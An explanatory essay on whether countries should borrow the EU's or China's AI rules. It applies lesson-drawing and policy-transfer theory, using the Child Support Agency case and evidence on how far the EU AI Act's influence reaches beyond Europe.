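# Lesson-drawing and policy transfer in AI regulation: whether countries should copy the EU's or China's AI rules

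## How Richard Rose tests whether a policy will work in another country

The European Union and China both have binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI), which legislators in other countries can copy. Political scientists studied this kind of borrowing long before AI laws existed. They call it policy transfer, meaning the use of knowledge about policies, institutions or ideas from one political setting to develop those of another. David Dolowitz and David Marsh built the best-known model of how and why policies move between countries. Richard Rose's slightly older method, lesson-drawing, is more practical. It helps a government judge, before it votes, whether a foreign policy would work at home. None of the three wrote about AI, so applying their methods to AI rules is an extension of their work.

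A legislature regulating AI must decide early whether to pass one law or several. *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, 2023) distinguishes horizontal regulation, which is one law for AI across all sectors, from vertical regulation, which is separate rules for particular kinds of AI. The EU leans towards horizontal regulation and China towards vertical, though each mixes in some of the other.

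The EU AI Act became law in 2024, and the EU amended it in 2026. It sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. The Act allows high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, only under strict duties. These include a conformity assessment, which is a check before sale that the product meets the legal requirements. Chatbots and similar systems are subject to transparency duties, and most other uses are subject to none. Providers of general-purpose models, the large models on which developers build other products, must document them, summarise their training data and respect EU copyright law, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, a critique from a US think tank, stresses that the Act applies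 to any company in the world whose AI reaches users in the EU, with fines of up to 7% of global turnover.

China has no comprehensive AI law. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has issued separate rules for different kinds of AI, often jointly with other ministries. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists four of them. Since March 2022, companies have had to file with the regulator any recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion. Rules on synthetic media such as deepfakes followed in January 2023 and require labels and the consent of the person imitated. The generative AI measures of August 2023 require lawful training data, security assessments and content in line with "core socialist values". Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry labels. Rules on chatbots that offer emotional companionship took effect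 on 15 July 2026, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026).

### Programmes and lessons

Rose argues that a country borrows a programme, the specific means of carrying out a policy, which includes a law and the agency, staff, money and procedures that put it into practice. Of these, a government can directly copy only the law. A parliament that adopted the text of China's generative AI measures would not acquire the government bodies or the daily enforcement work behind it. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) records that seven national bodies issued the measures, including the education ministry and the broadcasting regulator. In one campaign against AI misuse, the authorities removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

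A lesson is a conclusion about whether a programme in effect elsewhere could work at home. Rose (1991), in *What is Lesson-Drawing?*, asks "under what circumstances and to what extent" an effective programme can transfer. The conclusion may well be that it can't, so a government that studies a foreign law closely and decides against it has still drawn a lesson.

Page (2000), in *Future Governance and the Literature on Policy Transfer and Lesson Drawing*, notes that the words "in effect" exclude ideas that nobody has yet put into practice. Otherwise, the Russian Revolution might count as a British, German or Belgian transfer, depending on the nationality one gives to Marx's ideas. Applied strictly, the condition rules out a good part of the EU AI Act for now. Eight of the nine bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The ninth ban,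 on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, applies only from 2 December 2026. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk duties start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A foreign government can't yet study the effects of these high-risk duties, but it can study their wording and the EU's trouble in preparing for them. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards and had published one by October 2026.

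Rose distinguishes lessons from things that resemble them, such as symbolic references to foreign laws. A minister who invokes a foreign law to show that the government is modern, tough or European has not examined how the law works. Page, drawing on the political scientist Colin Bennett, lists such uses of foreign examples: putting an item on the agenda, calming domestic pressure, and legitimising a decision the government has already taken. These uses can be politically effective, but they involve no judgement about whether the programme would work.

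Rankings fall short for a different reason. A government embarrassed by its low place in a league table of AI readiness, for example, may start looking for lessons abroad. But the ranking doesn't show what the leading countries did or whether that caused their results.

Historical analogies are a harder case, because Rose does allow a government to learn across time, including from its own past. But an analogy rests on a likeness between two situations. Someone who argues that AI needs an international inspectorate because it is like nuclear power has gone straight from a resemblance to a remedy. To draw a lesson, they would have to explain how nuclear inspection works, what it depends on, and which of those things exist for AI.

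The last related approach is the study of diffusion, which developed through research on the American states. Researchers trace which governments adopt a policy, in what order, and whether wealth, ideology or geography predicts the pattern. Their findings are useful for understanding governments but provide very little evidence about the quality of the policy, since a bad law can spread quickly and a good one may not spread at all.

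### From dissatisfaction to a design

Rose begins by observing that governments do not normally look for new ideas. Officials work by routine, and as long as the routine produces tolerable results, they have no reason to read foreign statutes. They start searching when they become dissatisfied with the status quo. Because they want relief from a problem rather than the best programme in the world, they may well stop at the first programme that seems to offer relief.

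The search begins with a scan of programmes in effect elsewhere. A government could in theory scan everywhere, but Rose argues that four influences narrow the search: a subjective sense of which countries are close to one's own, networks of experts who know each other across borders, interdependence between governments, and the authority of intergovernmental bodies. In a later paper, he describes this closeness as more psychological than geographical. He also warns there that poorer countries tend to study what rich countries do now, when they should study what those countries did while they were becoming rich.

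Chance and habit also affect which countries a government borrows from, as Japan's borrowing in the late nineteenth century shows. Page retells several episodes from the work of the sociologist Eleanor Westney. The official who brought the British postal system to Japan had gone to England to negotiate a railway loan, and he gathered information on the post on his own initiative because it impressed him. Japan later began to borrow from German policing partly because it had already taken its local government and legal system from Germany. A government carefully comparing its options would not choose in either of these ways. Sometimes a stronger country or a lender leaves a government little choice about what to adopt, and then its search for a model hardly matters.

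Once a government has found a programme it might copy, Rose says it needs a model of that programme. The model is a generic account of cause and effect that leaves out incidental local detail. It sets out what the programme requires, what those requirements produce, and how. Travellers' impressions are not enough. Page describes how Rudolf von Gneist held up English local government as an example for Germany, based on an interpretation that was "in places eccentric".

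It also helps to know why the programme was created. Sweden's independent government agencies go back to a seventeenth-century device for restricting the power of Parliament. Reformers in the late twentieth century admired them as efficient modern management, so they were judging the agencies by a purpose the founders never had.

Rose did not model AI rules, but a rough model of the EU's rules on hiring software would work as follows. The law requires the provider to test the software and document the results. Someone checks the tests against a technical standard. Employers can then buy only software that has passed, so fewer applicants lose a job because of a faulty tool. Each step needs someone to carry it out. The checker also needs a standard to check against, and a provider loses little by skipping the tests unless an authority can take its product off the market.

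The government then compares the model with the programme it already has. It nearly always has one, even if that is only general labour law and an overworked inspectorate. The comparison shows which parts of the model the country has, which it lacks, and which have a local equivalent. Page's examples suggest how basic the gaps can be. A federal state can't adopt a programme that depends on a strong central government without changing it substantially. Contracting out public services requires firms large and professional enough to bid for the work, and many developing countries don't have them.

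The government designs its own programme only after that, and Rose distinguishes five ways of doing so. Copying means adopting the foreign programme largely intact. It makes most sense where the two jurisdictions already have a lot in common, as two states of one federation do. Emulation means keeping the original as the standard but adjusting it for local circumstances. Hybridization combines elements of programmes from two places. A law that used the EU's risk tiers together with China's register of algorithms would be a hybrid, and O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan come close to recommending one when they describe the two regimes as a menu from which other countries can choose and adapt. Synthesis combines elements from three or more places.

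The fifth way is inspiration, where something officials see abroad prompts them to invent a programme that does not yet exist anywhere. Rose includes it but doubts that it belongs, because of how a lesson is defined. If the new programme has no counterpart in operation, there is nothing to observe, and any forecast of how it will perform is speculation. A government whose law was merely "inspired by" the EU's therefore can't cite the EU's experience as evidence that its own will work. This is not an argument against invention, since every programme began that way.

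### Judging a programme before adopting it

Rose's procedure ends with a "prospective evaluation", a judgement made before adoption about how the foreign programme would perform in the borrowing country. Ordinary evaluation looks at results after a programme has been adopted. A prospective evaluation combines evidence of how the programme works where it is already in use with a forecast of what the same causes will produce under different conditions.

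The first is vocational training. In the 1980s, Britain wanted a workforce as skilled as Germany's and borrowed from the German system of training young people on the job. German firms can run this system because they employ Meisters, master workers who are qualified both to practise their trade and to teach it. Britain had no comparable group, so its trainees were placed in workshops without the people needed to teach them the skill. Rose and Günter Wignanek concluded that Britain would first have to build up such a group. Legislation cannot do that quickly, because masters have to learn the trade before they can teach it.

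Page adds that, besides Meisters, Britain lacked organisations able to do what German chambers of commerce do in training, and that this limited how far the German example could shape the Training and Enterprise Councils, the local bodies Britain set up to run its schemes.

Japan's borrowing of the British post office went better. The British system moved letters by rail, and Japan had almost no railways. If trains had been essential, a prospective evaluation would have been negative. But the model only requires somebody to carry the mail between offices reliably and on a schedule, and Japan could do this with runners, which is emulation in Rose's sense. The substitution worked because the runners did the same job as the trains, if more slowly, whereas nobody in a British workshop did the job of a Meister.

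According to Westney, fitting the new postal system into the Japanese state raised problems that took decades to solve and seriously held back the growth of the post. Even a sound emulation can be slow and expensive. The British Post Office, which had been Japan's model, later borrowed some features of the Japanese system.

Can anything general be said in advance about which programmes will travel? In a 1993 book, *Lesson-Drawing in Public Policy*, Rose offered a set of hypotheses, which Page summarises. A programme should transfer more easily where:

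- it depends less on its context;
- other organisations can stand in for the ones that deliver it at home;
- the two countries have similar resources to put into it;
- its mechanism of cause and effect is simple;
- the change it brings about is small;
- it deals with matters in which the two countries depend on each other;
- policy makers largely agree on the values involved.

The two examples fit the list reasonably well. Carrying letters is a simple mechanism, and one set of carriers can replace another. German training depends heavily on its context, and there was no substitute for its key people. On scale of change, though, the list would have favoured the wrong case, because a national postal service was surely a bigger upheaval for Japan than a new training scheme was for Britain. Rose offered the items on the list as hypotheses and did not weight them, so a government that finds four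 in its favour and three against will still have to decide which matter most for the programme it is considering.

Lodge and James (2003), in *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research*, reasonably question whether lesson-drawing is a distinct form of policy-making. Without the foreign country, Rose's steps look much like any textbook account of rational decision-making: notice a problem, collect options, forecast their results and choose. This probably matters more to political scientists than to legislators, since a checklist can help catch a missing trainer without being a theory of its own. Page's objection is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the method. Doing it properly is "extremely exacting" because it takes detailed knowledge of how a programme works in two countries, and few people have published the results of trying. Relatively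 few of the works cited in Rose's own book draw a specific lesson about a specific policy.

A government with a forecast it trusts must still decide whether it wants the programme. Rose separates this question of desirability from practicality, or whether the programme would work. Evidence from abroad bears directly on practicality, which is largely a technical matter, but it can inform but not settle the argument about desirability, which depends on political values. There are four possible outcomes, since a programme can be only practical, only desirable, both or neither.

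| | Likely to work here | Likely to fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | A good candidate for adoption | The "siren call": attractive, and likely to end badly |
| Not wanted | A workable programme that the government turns down on principle | No case for adoption on either ground |

Three of the four cells pose little danger. A government doesn't need to be talked out of a programme it neither wants nor could run, and a workable programme that conflicts with its values will find few sponsors. The dangerous cell is the siren call, where everyone involved wants a programme that the country can't run. In the case of German training in Britain, the goal was popular and the foreign results were real, but Britain lacked the means to achieve them. Officials who write prospective evaluations know that a negative one is unwelcome when politicians badly want the programme.

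A programme's classification can change, because Rose describes judgements of desirability and practicality as uncertain and unstable. An election can suddenly make a programme desirable even though it is no more practical than before, while a decade of staff training can make it more practical but no more desirable. Rose treats lesson-drawing as part of a contested political process, in which participants often want a particular answer before they have looked abroad.

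## How policies move between countries and why some transfers fail

Rose's method assumes that a government is free not to borrow a policy. Dolowitz and Marsh also count borrowing under pressure and borrowing that goes wrong as policy transfer. They reviewed the existing research in a 1996 article and developed a fuller framework in *Learning from abroad* (2000).

The framework is a set of questions a researcher can ask about any case. Why did the government borrow, and who took part? What did it borrow, from where, and how closely did it follow the original? What obstacles did it face, and did the result succeed?

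In 1996, Dolowitz and Marsh listed elected officials, parties, civil servants, pressure groups, independent experts and supranational institutions as possible participants in policy transfer, and in 2000 they added consultants, non-governmental organisations and multinational companies (Benson and Jordan, 2011, *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research?*). Dolowitz and Marsh expect officials to look for policies first in their own country's past and only then abroad.

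### What moves, and how much of it

Dolowitz and Marsh list eight things that can move between countries: policy goals, policy content, policy instruments, policy programmes, institutions, ideologies, ideas and attitudes, and negative lessons. For a legislature, the important differences are between goals, instruments and programmes. A goal is what the government wants, such as fewer job applicants rejected by faulty software. An instrument is a tool for achieving it, such as a conformity assessment or a fine. A programme, in Rose's sense, also includes the people who carry out the assessments and collect the fines. A country said to have "adopted the EU model" may have taken any of the three.

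Policy goals move between countries more easily than the other parts of a policy. Stone (2012), in *Transfer and translation of policy*, points out that governments can agree on a broad objective, such as reducing the number of smokers, and pursue it in very different ways. Think tanks, foundations and professional networks are good at spreading such ideas, a process Stone calls soft transfer. Hard transfer, of laws and working practices, needs officials with the authority to act and happens less often.

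Negative lessons differ from other kinds of transfer because a government that learns what to avoid may not adopt anything from abroad. Stone (2017), in *Understanding the transfer of policy failure*, cites a study of endangered species law in Canada. After watching 30 years of heavy regulation in the United States, Canadian policy makers chose a law that favoured voluntary stewardship. A researcher looking only for similar laws would miss this transfer, even though American experience helped shape the Canadian law.

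Dolowitz and Marsh distinguish four degrees of closeness between a borrowed policy and the original, while Rose lists five ways of drawing a lesson. Dolowitz and Marsh merge Rose's hybridization and synthesis into one category, combinations, which loses little. They also define emulation differently. Rose uses the word for adjusting the foreign programme itself, but they use it for taking the ideas behind the programme, with or without the details. A country that adopted the EU's idea of sorting AI by risk but wrote its own categories and duties would be emulating the EU by their definition, but probably not by Rose's. Rose's definition is more useful for assessing a bill because the bill can be compared with an original.

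The obstacles in the framework come largely from Rose's 1993 book. They include complexity, a lack of resources, past decisions, existing institutions and ideological differences between the two countries.

### From free choice to imposition

The 1996 article divided transfer into voluntary and coercive kinds. Coercion is direct when a government or supranational body pushes another government into adopting a policy, and indirect when countries are so interdependent that one has to respond to what another does. In 2000 Dolowitz and Marsh replaced this division with a continuum.

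Policy transfer ranges from voluntary to coerced. Lesson-drawing by a perfectly rational government is at the voluntary end, though no real government is perfectly rational. Lesson-drawing under bounded rationality is next, by officials with limited time and patchy information. Further along, borrowing is still formally voluntary, but the government feels it has to act, perhaps because it fears seeming backward or losing investment. Market pressure from the EU usually belongs here. Treaty obligations and loan conditions are closer to coercion. Direct imposition is at the far end, as when an occupying power rewrites a defeated country's laws.

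Cases can be hard to place on this line. EU member states must apply EU law, but their ministers first approve it in the Council, so Benson and Jordan call it debatable whether this is coercion. A government that was outvoted, or that took office after the vote, might consider it coercion.

The reasons a country borrows a policy can also change over time. According to a summary by PoliSciData, Jean-Frédéric Morin and Richard Gold studied intellectual property law in 121 developing countries over more than 14 years. They found that coercion commonly started the borrowing, but its direct influence then faded. Agreements between states, the socialisation of officials and competition between regulators took over, each reinforcing the others.

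Persuasion and pressure are often hard to separate. The International Monetary Fund attaches conditions to its loans, but it also trains officials, mostly economists, from developing countries. Stone describes this kind of long-term persuasion as a form of indirect coercion, but notes that the trainees can accept, adapt or reject what they hear.

A country under pressure to adopt a programme has less reason to find out whether the programme suits it. If passing a law unlocks a loan or membership of an organisation, the lender or organisation may be satisfied with the text alone. Stone notes that countries seeking to join the EU passed laws to meet its standards even when they lacked the capacity to implement them. The privatisation programmes that the IMF and the World Bank promoted in the late twentieth century depended on strong property rights and a sophisticated legal system, which many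 borrowing countries did not yet have, and corruption often followed. The World Bank has since put more effort into winning over local policy makers, though it still attaches conditions to loans.

### The Child Support Agency

Dolowitz and Marsh argue that three defects make a borrowed policy more likely to fail. The borrower may know too little about how the programme works in its original country (uninformed transfer), leave out elements the original needed to succeed (incomplete transfer), or neglect economic, social, political or ideological differences between the two countries (inappropriate transfer). Their main example, Britain's Child Support Agency, has all three defects.

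The agency began work in 1993 to make absent parents pay maintenance for their children. Figures from the Centre for Public Impact explain why the government wanted it. Between 1980 and 1989, the number of lone parents on Income Support, a means-tested benefit, rose from 330,000 to 770,000. The cost of benefit rose from £1.3 billion in 1981–2 to £4.3 billion in 1990–1. Only 22% of Income Support claimants were receiving maintenance in 1989.

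Margaret Thatcher's government looked to the United States' existing system for enforcing child support. According to Dolowitz and Marsh, British officials relied mainly on Wisconsin's version and knew too little about how it worked. Cotter adds in a doctoral thesis, *Failure Foreseeable and Foreseen* (2015), that Wisconsin had not reduced spending on benefits for lone parents, the result Thatcher most wanted to reproduce.

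The transfer was incomplete because Britain left out the courts that gave the American system its flexibility, and the British agency applied a rigid formula. Cotter notes that the formula ignored property settlements separated couples had already agreed, so a father who had given up his share of the house could still face a full bill. Wisconsin had also introduced its system gradually, which gave officials time to correct problems, whereas Britain introduced the whole scheme at once.

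The transfer was inappropriate because the two systems had different purposes. Britain's main aim was to cut public spending. Irwin Garfinkel, an architect of the Wisconsin system, later said its planners had never had this aim and had meant to spend any savings on reducing poverty further. His first rule for the British was "don't make budget savings an objective". Cotter also sees a cultural difference, arguing that people used to the British welfare state found the agency more intrusive than Americans found theirs. This is plausible, but Cotter's direct evidence is thin, mainly one former minister's recollection.

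In its first year, Britain's Child Support Agency was in administrative chaos, missed its targets and faced parents who refused to cooperate. Two successive governments then spent much parliamentary time trying to repair it, according to Dolowitz (2001) in *The British Child Support Agency*.

Cotter's interviews and documents complicate this account by showing that only part of the government was looking at Wisconsin. The Department of Social Security and the Lord Chancellor's Office preferred Australia's system, which they considered more reliable. Thatcher and the Treasury overruled them on most of its distinctive features.

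| | Australia | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Less poverty among lone parents | Lower public spending, for Thatcher and the Treasury |
| Collection | Through the tax office | Through the social security department |
| What a lone parent on benefit gains | Keeps between half and three-quarters of the maintenance | Nothing, until maintenance takes the family off benefit |
| Introduction | In stages, with the formula only for cases after 1989 | All at once, with existing cases included |

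Cotter calls the result an incoherent dual transfer, meaning that two groups put conflicting foreign models into one law without agreeing on how to combine them. Some of the evidence comes from unnamed ministers speaking two decades later, who had an obvious reason to blame the Treasury. But if Cotter is broadly right, "uninformed" doesn't describe the transfer well. Garfinkel says his team told the British not to make savings a main objective, and the responsible departments had studied an alternative. The people with the relevant knowledge lost an argument to people with more power, and more research on Wisconsin would probably not have helped them.

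### Do the three types explain anything?

Lodge and James object to policy transfer for some of the same reasons they object to lesson-drawing, including that it is very difficult to distinguish from other kinds of policy-making. Most ministries use some knowledge from another place or an earlier period, and since Dolowitz and Marsh count a country's own past as a source, a department that revises one of its old laws may be engaged in transfer too. Benson and Jordan, though much more sympathetic, admit that almost any movement of knowledge could now qualify. *Politics, Power and Policy transfer* credits the framework with setting a still-relevant research agenda, but repeats an older complaint that it takes in a "vast domain" of policy-making.

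Lodge and James also complain that the framework combines conflicting theories. Explaining why officials adopt a law after weighing the evidence requires a different kind of theory from explaining why they adopt one because a lender insists. Putting both on one continuum makes them look like different degrees of the same thing, without showing which theory a researcher should use for cases in the middle.

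Their criticism of the three types of failure is harder to answer. They argue that Dolowitz and Marsh redescribe failure as a form of transfer without giving independent reasons for it. One of the three types is incomplete transfer, but every borrower leaves something out. When Japan copied the British post office, it left out the trains, and nobody calls that transfer incomplete, because runners carried the mail well enough. If the letters had arrived weeks late, an analyst could have called the transfer incomplete because the trains were missing, but the label would only have restated that the letters were late. To explain the failure, the analyst would need separate evidence that the missing part did a necessary job and that nothing else was doing it.

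Before Lodge and James wrote, Dolowitz and Marsh had made a case for their approach, which treats transfer as both an effect and a cause. A researcher can ask why Britain borrowed from Wisconsin, then use the answer to help explain what the borrowing did to the agency. Thatcher looked to Wisconsin because she hoped to save money. The same hope explains why the British formula was so rigid and why lone parents on benefit kept none of the maintenance, which in turn helps explain why so many parents resisted. Someone could test this causal explanation against the documents, and it doesn't need the words "incomplete" and "inappropriate".

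It is also only a partial explanation, and Dolowitz claims no more than that. Cotter identifies twelve causes of the agency's failure, including unattainable targets, an unrealistic timetable, the lack of any trial run and weak scrutiny in Parliament. A British agency with no foreign model could have had all of these problems. To show how much the borrowing contributed, a researcher would need to compare the agency with home-grown programmes that the same government introduced just as hurriedly.

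The three types of failed transfer are weak as explanations after the event, but they are more useful as questions before it, because officials can investigate all of them while a bill is still in draft. Officials can ask whether anyone has studied the programme's results at home, including the bad ones; which parts the bill leaves out, and who will do what those parts did; and which differences between the two countries affect the parts that remain. Much of this is already in Rose's prospective evaluation, as Lodge and James might point out. Dolowitz and Marsh add a reason to ask who wants the transfer and what pressure they are under, since this affects which answers people look for.

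### Policies change on the way

Stone objects to the idea of failed transfer. The three types use the foreign original as the benchmark, so departures from it count as possible defects. But Stone argues that straightforward copying is unusual. Consultants, academics, international bodies and local officials all reinterpret a policy as it moves, and the people who run it adapt it again. Stone calls this process translation. It normally produces hybrids, and a law that looks quite different from its foreign source may be doing what the people who adopted it wanted.

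In one of Stone's examples, Chinese policy makers have tended to take pieces from several foreign and domestic sources and fit them gradually into existing institutions, so the result is incomplete by the standard of any one source. East Asian governments have been similarly selective about the EU's model of regional integration. European scholars who looked for EU-style legal institutions in Asia tended to miss this looser borrowing of ideas.

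This is a fair correction to anyone who judges borrowed laws by how closely they resemble the original. Stone also wants to abandon the term "failed policy transfer", which seems too generous. Some countries reversed civil service reforms after joining the EU, when the European Commission could no longer penalise them. Stone warns against quickly calling this regression, since policies keep changing after they arrive. Yet a citizen who had hoped for a more professional civil service would have good reason to call it a failure. Translation mostly concerns how closely a programme resembles its source, which is a separate question from whether it achieves its goals. The Child Support Agency, for example, did badly by the standards of the British ministers who created it.

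Even a faithful copy can fail if the original policy never worked. The United States introduced performance-related pay for its federal civil service in a 1978 law. Researchers have since studied the scheme extensively and found it largely unsuccessful, but Stone reports that governments in Europe and Australia have continued to adopt it.

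## How far the EU AI Act has spread to foreign companies and laws

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond the EU the Brussels effect. It is de facto when companies apply the rules to what they sell elsewhere, even in countries that never adopted them, and de jure when other governments pass laws modelled on the EU's. The best-known case in technology is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, which had both effects. EU politicians hoped the AI Act would spread in the same way. When the Council of the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it said in a press release that the law "can set a global standard".

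### How a large market's rules become global

Bradford's theory starts from the choices of a company that sells in many countries. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists five conditions under which such a company would follow EU rules everywhere:

- the EU market is too valuable to leave;
- the EU has the expertise and the power to write rules and enforce them;
- the rules are strict enough that a product which meets them is probably legal elsewhere too;
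- the rules apply to something inelastic, meaning that stricter regulation does little to reduce demand or drive business out of the EU;
- the product is non-divisible, meaning that a separate version for the EU would be impossible or would cost too much.

The GDPR met these conditions well. Companies had to rebuild the systems that collected and stored personal data, and then had little reason to run a second, laxer system for people outside the EU. The same may be true of some AI products. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, describe "early forking", where a developer has to change a basic feature near the start of development and must then maintain two sets of technology to sell two versions.

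Siegmann and Anderljung also describe four routes to the de jure form. A government may think the EU's law is good and suits its own goals. The EU may promote its model in international negotiations. If companies already comply with EU rules, it is cheaper for their own government to adopt similar ones, and the companies may lobby for them. The EU can attach conditions to trade.

These routes are far apart on Dolowitz and Marsh's continuum from voluntary to coercive transfer. A government that adopts the EU's model because it prefers that model is near the voluntary end, and one that adopts it to keep access to trade is close to coercion. Negotiation and business lobbying fall somewhere between. The de facto form is harder to place because no government borrows anything. A company freely chooses to extend EU rules to Kenya, for example, but Kenya's government has no say. If that government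 then legislates to match the products already on sale, it is responding to what Dolowitz and Marsh called indirect coercion in 1996.

The Act also binds many foreign companies directly, and Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes this legal reach from voluntary corporate adoption. A Canadian company that follows the Act when it serves German customers is obeying the law. Bradford's de facto effect occurs only if the company voluntarily gives its Canadian customers the same protections.

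### The 2022 forecast

Two years before the Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of it. Among companies, they expected the effect mainly in high-risk systems, which they estimated at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Candidates included medical devices, some systems for managing workers and some legal software. They thought the effect was less likely for credit scoring and many government systems because those markets are more regional. They also saw a modest chance that companies would label AI-generated content outside the EU, since removing the labels could look dishonest.

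They expected the governments of the EU's major trading partners to be especially likely to follow the EU. They thought China was more likely to follow than the United States because it had borrowed from EU law before. Alex Engler was more doubtful in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published the same year. He expected companies to differ widely in how easily they could keep their EU business separate.

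It is too early to check the main prediction about companies, because the EU has delayed the high-risk duties. The Council gave the delay final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), about five weeks before most of the duties were due to apply. Until a company has to build a compliant hiring system for the EU, it has no such system to sell elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung correctly anticipated that the EU might add rules for large general-purpose models, which legislators did after ChatGPT appeared.

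Siegmann and Anderljung's predictions about governments have been less accurate. China has largely followed its own path, and the US federal government has become openly hostile to EU technology rules. They thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they correctly expected that the United States would not pass stricter rules than the EU, but American influence can also lead other governments to loosen their rules. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* asks whether American deregulation was encouraging the EU to loosen its own law. The delay is consistent with that, although European companies had also been pressing for one and the technical standards weren't ready.

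### What companies say and what they do

In July 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company, published an analysis of AI disclosures by 2,973 companies worldwide. According to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, 47% of the companies that cited the Act are based outside the EU. The Foundation took this as evidence of a Brussels effect that was "not yet broad-based" but visible and significant.

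The 47% is a share of a small group. Only 13% of the companies in the sample name any formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those name the Act. This is about 7% of the sample, or roughly 200 companies. Just under 100 of them are based outside the EU, including about 34 in the United States. The share of all the world's companies that name the Act is probably even lower, because the Foundation chose its sample largely by market value and number of employees.

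Companies still cite the Act much more often than other frameworks. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), an earlier report on the same data, found that 12% of the companies naming a framework cited the US standards agency NIST's risk management framework, and 10% cited international ISO standards. The pattern by industry and region also fits Bradford's theory. Information technology firms make up nearly 40% of the companies outside the EU that cite the Act. Asian companies make up 43% of the sample but only about 28% of that non-EU group, and those that cite it are mostly technology firms in global supply chains.

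But a company that cites the Act may not have changed its practices. The Foundation built the dataset by having a language model record only what public documents stated explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could then correct or add to their entries. The dataset is therefore a good record of what companies disclose. In the full sample, 43.7% report an AI strategy, but only 12.4% report a policy requiring human oversight of AI systems and 2.7% report a formal register of their AI models.

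Hajdari adds that the non-EU companies citing the Act do better than EU ones on planning, board oversight and openness about data. The Act may have caused this, but it is at least as likely that big technology firms, which have large compliance departments, are more inclined both to adopt such practices and to mention the Act. Comparing these disclosures with the same companies' disclosures from before 2024 would help separate the two explanations.

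The other problem is that a head office abroad does not exempt a company from the Act. Hajdari first says that nearly half the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow it, but later says that it can bind foreign firms too. Many of the American companies in the group do a lot of business in the EU, so they may be citing a law they have to obey. A researcher looking for a de facto Brussels effect would need to know what these companies offer customers outside the EU, which the headquarters figure doesn't show.

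Studies of what companies publish outside the EU have found little influence from the Act. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI developers still use the GDPR's vocabulary in their privacy policies, but that the Act has left "only faint traces". Only Mistral, a French company, referred to it. However, the Act mostly covers matters other than privacy, so privacy policies may show little of its influence, and its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only a few months.

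Compliance was incomplete even where the Act clearly applied. In August 2026, days after the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models took effect, the AI Accountability Lab counted 39 of the training-data summaries that the Act requires and judged that about 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, provides the clearest example of a company extending an EU rule worldwide. Since August 2026, the Act has required providers of many AI systems to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Plain text is difficult to mark, and one common technique slightly alters the model's choice of words to create a detectable pattern. Anthropic built its text watermark into its models globally and explicitly linked the decision to the Act, according to *The EU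 AI Act*, a September 2026 briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. Some users were angry that a watermark could affect the text they received.

Slaughter and May suggest that Anthropic may have been more concerned with saving computing power, since running different models in different regions is very expensive. A decision made for that reason would still be an example of the Brussels effect, because Bradford assumes only that a separate EU version sometimes costs companies more than it is worth, not that they admire EU rules.

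Many of the Act's other duties are easier to confine to Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) draws on Christoph's argument that a provider can sell the same model everywhere but give only its European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures. Building the model is the expensive part and is already done, so limiting the extra paperwork to one market costs little. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) similarly argues that car makers and medical technology firms can adapt their AI to each market, and that users can replace one model with another far more easily than they can leave a social network.

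Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda's counterargument that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, which makes them costly to vary by country. Both arguments can be right because they concern different duties. A maker of hiring software can write a longer manual just for Europe, but a developer that retrains a model to refuse dangerous requests usually changes it for all users. A de facto effect is therefore more likely for the rules on general-purpose models than for much of the high-risk regime, where Siegmann and Anderljung expected it most.

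Companies can also respond by offering Europeans less. Slaughter and May expect some companies to delay features in the EU or leave them out. Some American firms responded to earlier EU rules, such as the 2022 Digital Services Act on online platforms, by redesigning only their European services. This example comes from *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion piece that is otherwise optimistic about the AI Act's influence.

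### What legislatures have borrowed

Norway comes closest to copying the Act. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank, says Norway is incorporating it into national law. But Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), whose members agree by treaty to adopt most EU single-market law, so Norway's example is weak evidence of how attractive other countries find the Act. Switzerland, which is outside the EEA, has chosen targeted changes to its existing laws while trying to keep them compatible with the EU's.

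Brazil's bill 2338/2023 is the best example of what Rose calls emulation, which means borrowing with local adjustments. It sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk. Almada describes its framework as inspired by the EU's, with more emphasis on fundamental rights. Pressure from industry weakened some of the high-risk provisions before the Senate passed the bill in December 2024. The Senate then sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, but it had not become law by September 2026.

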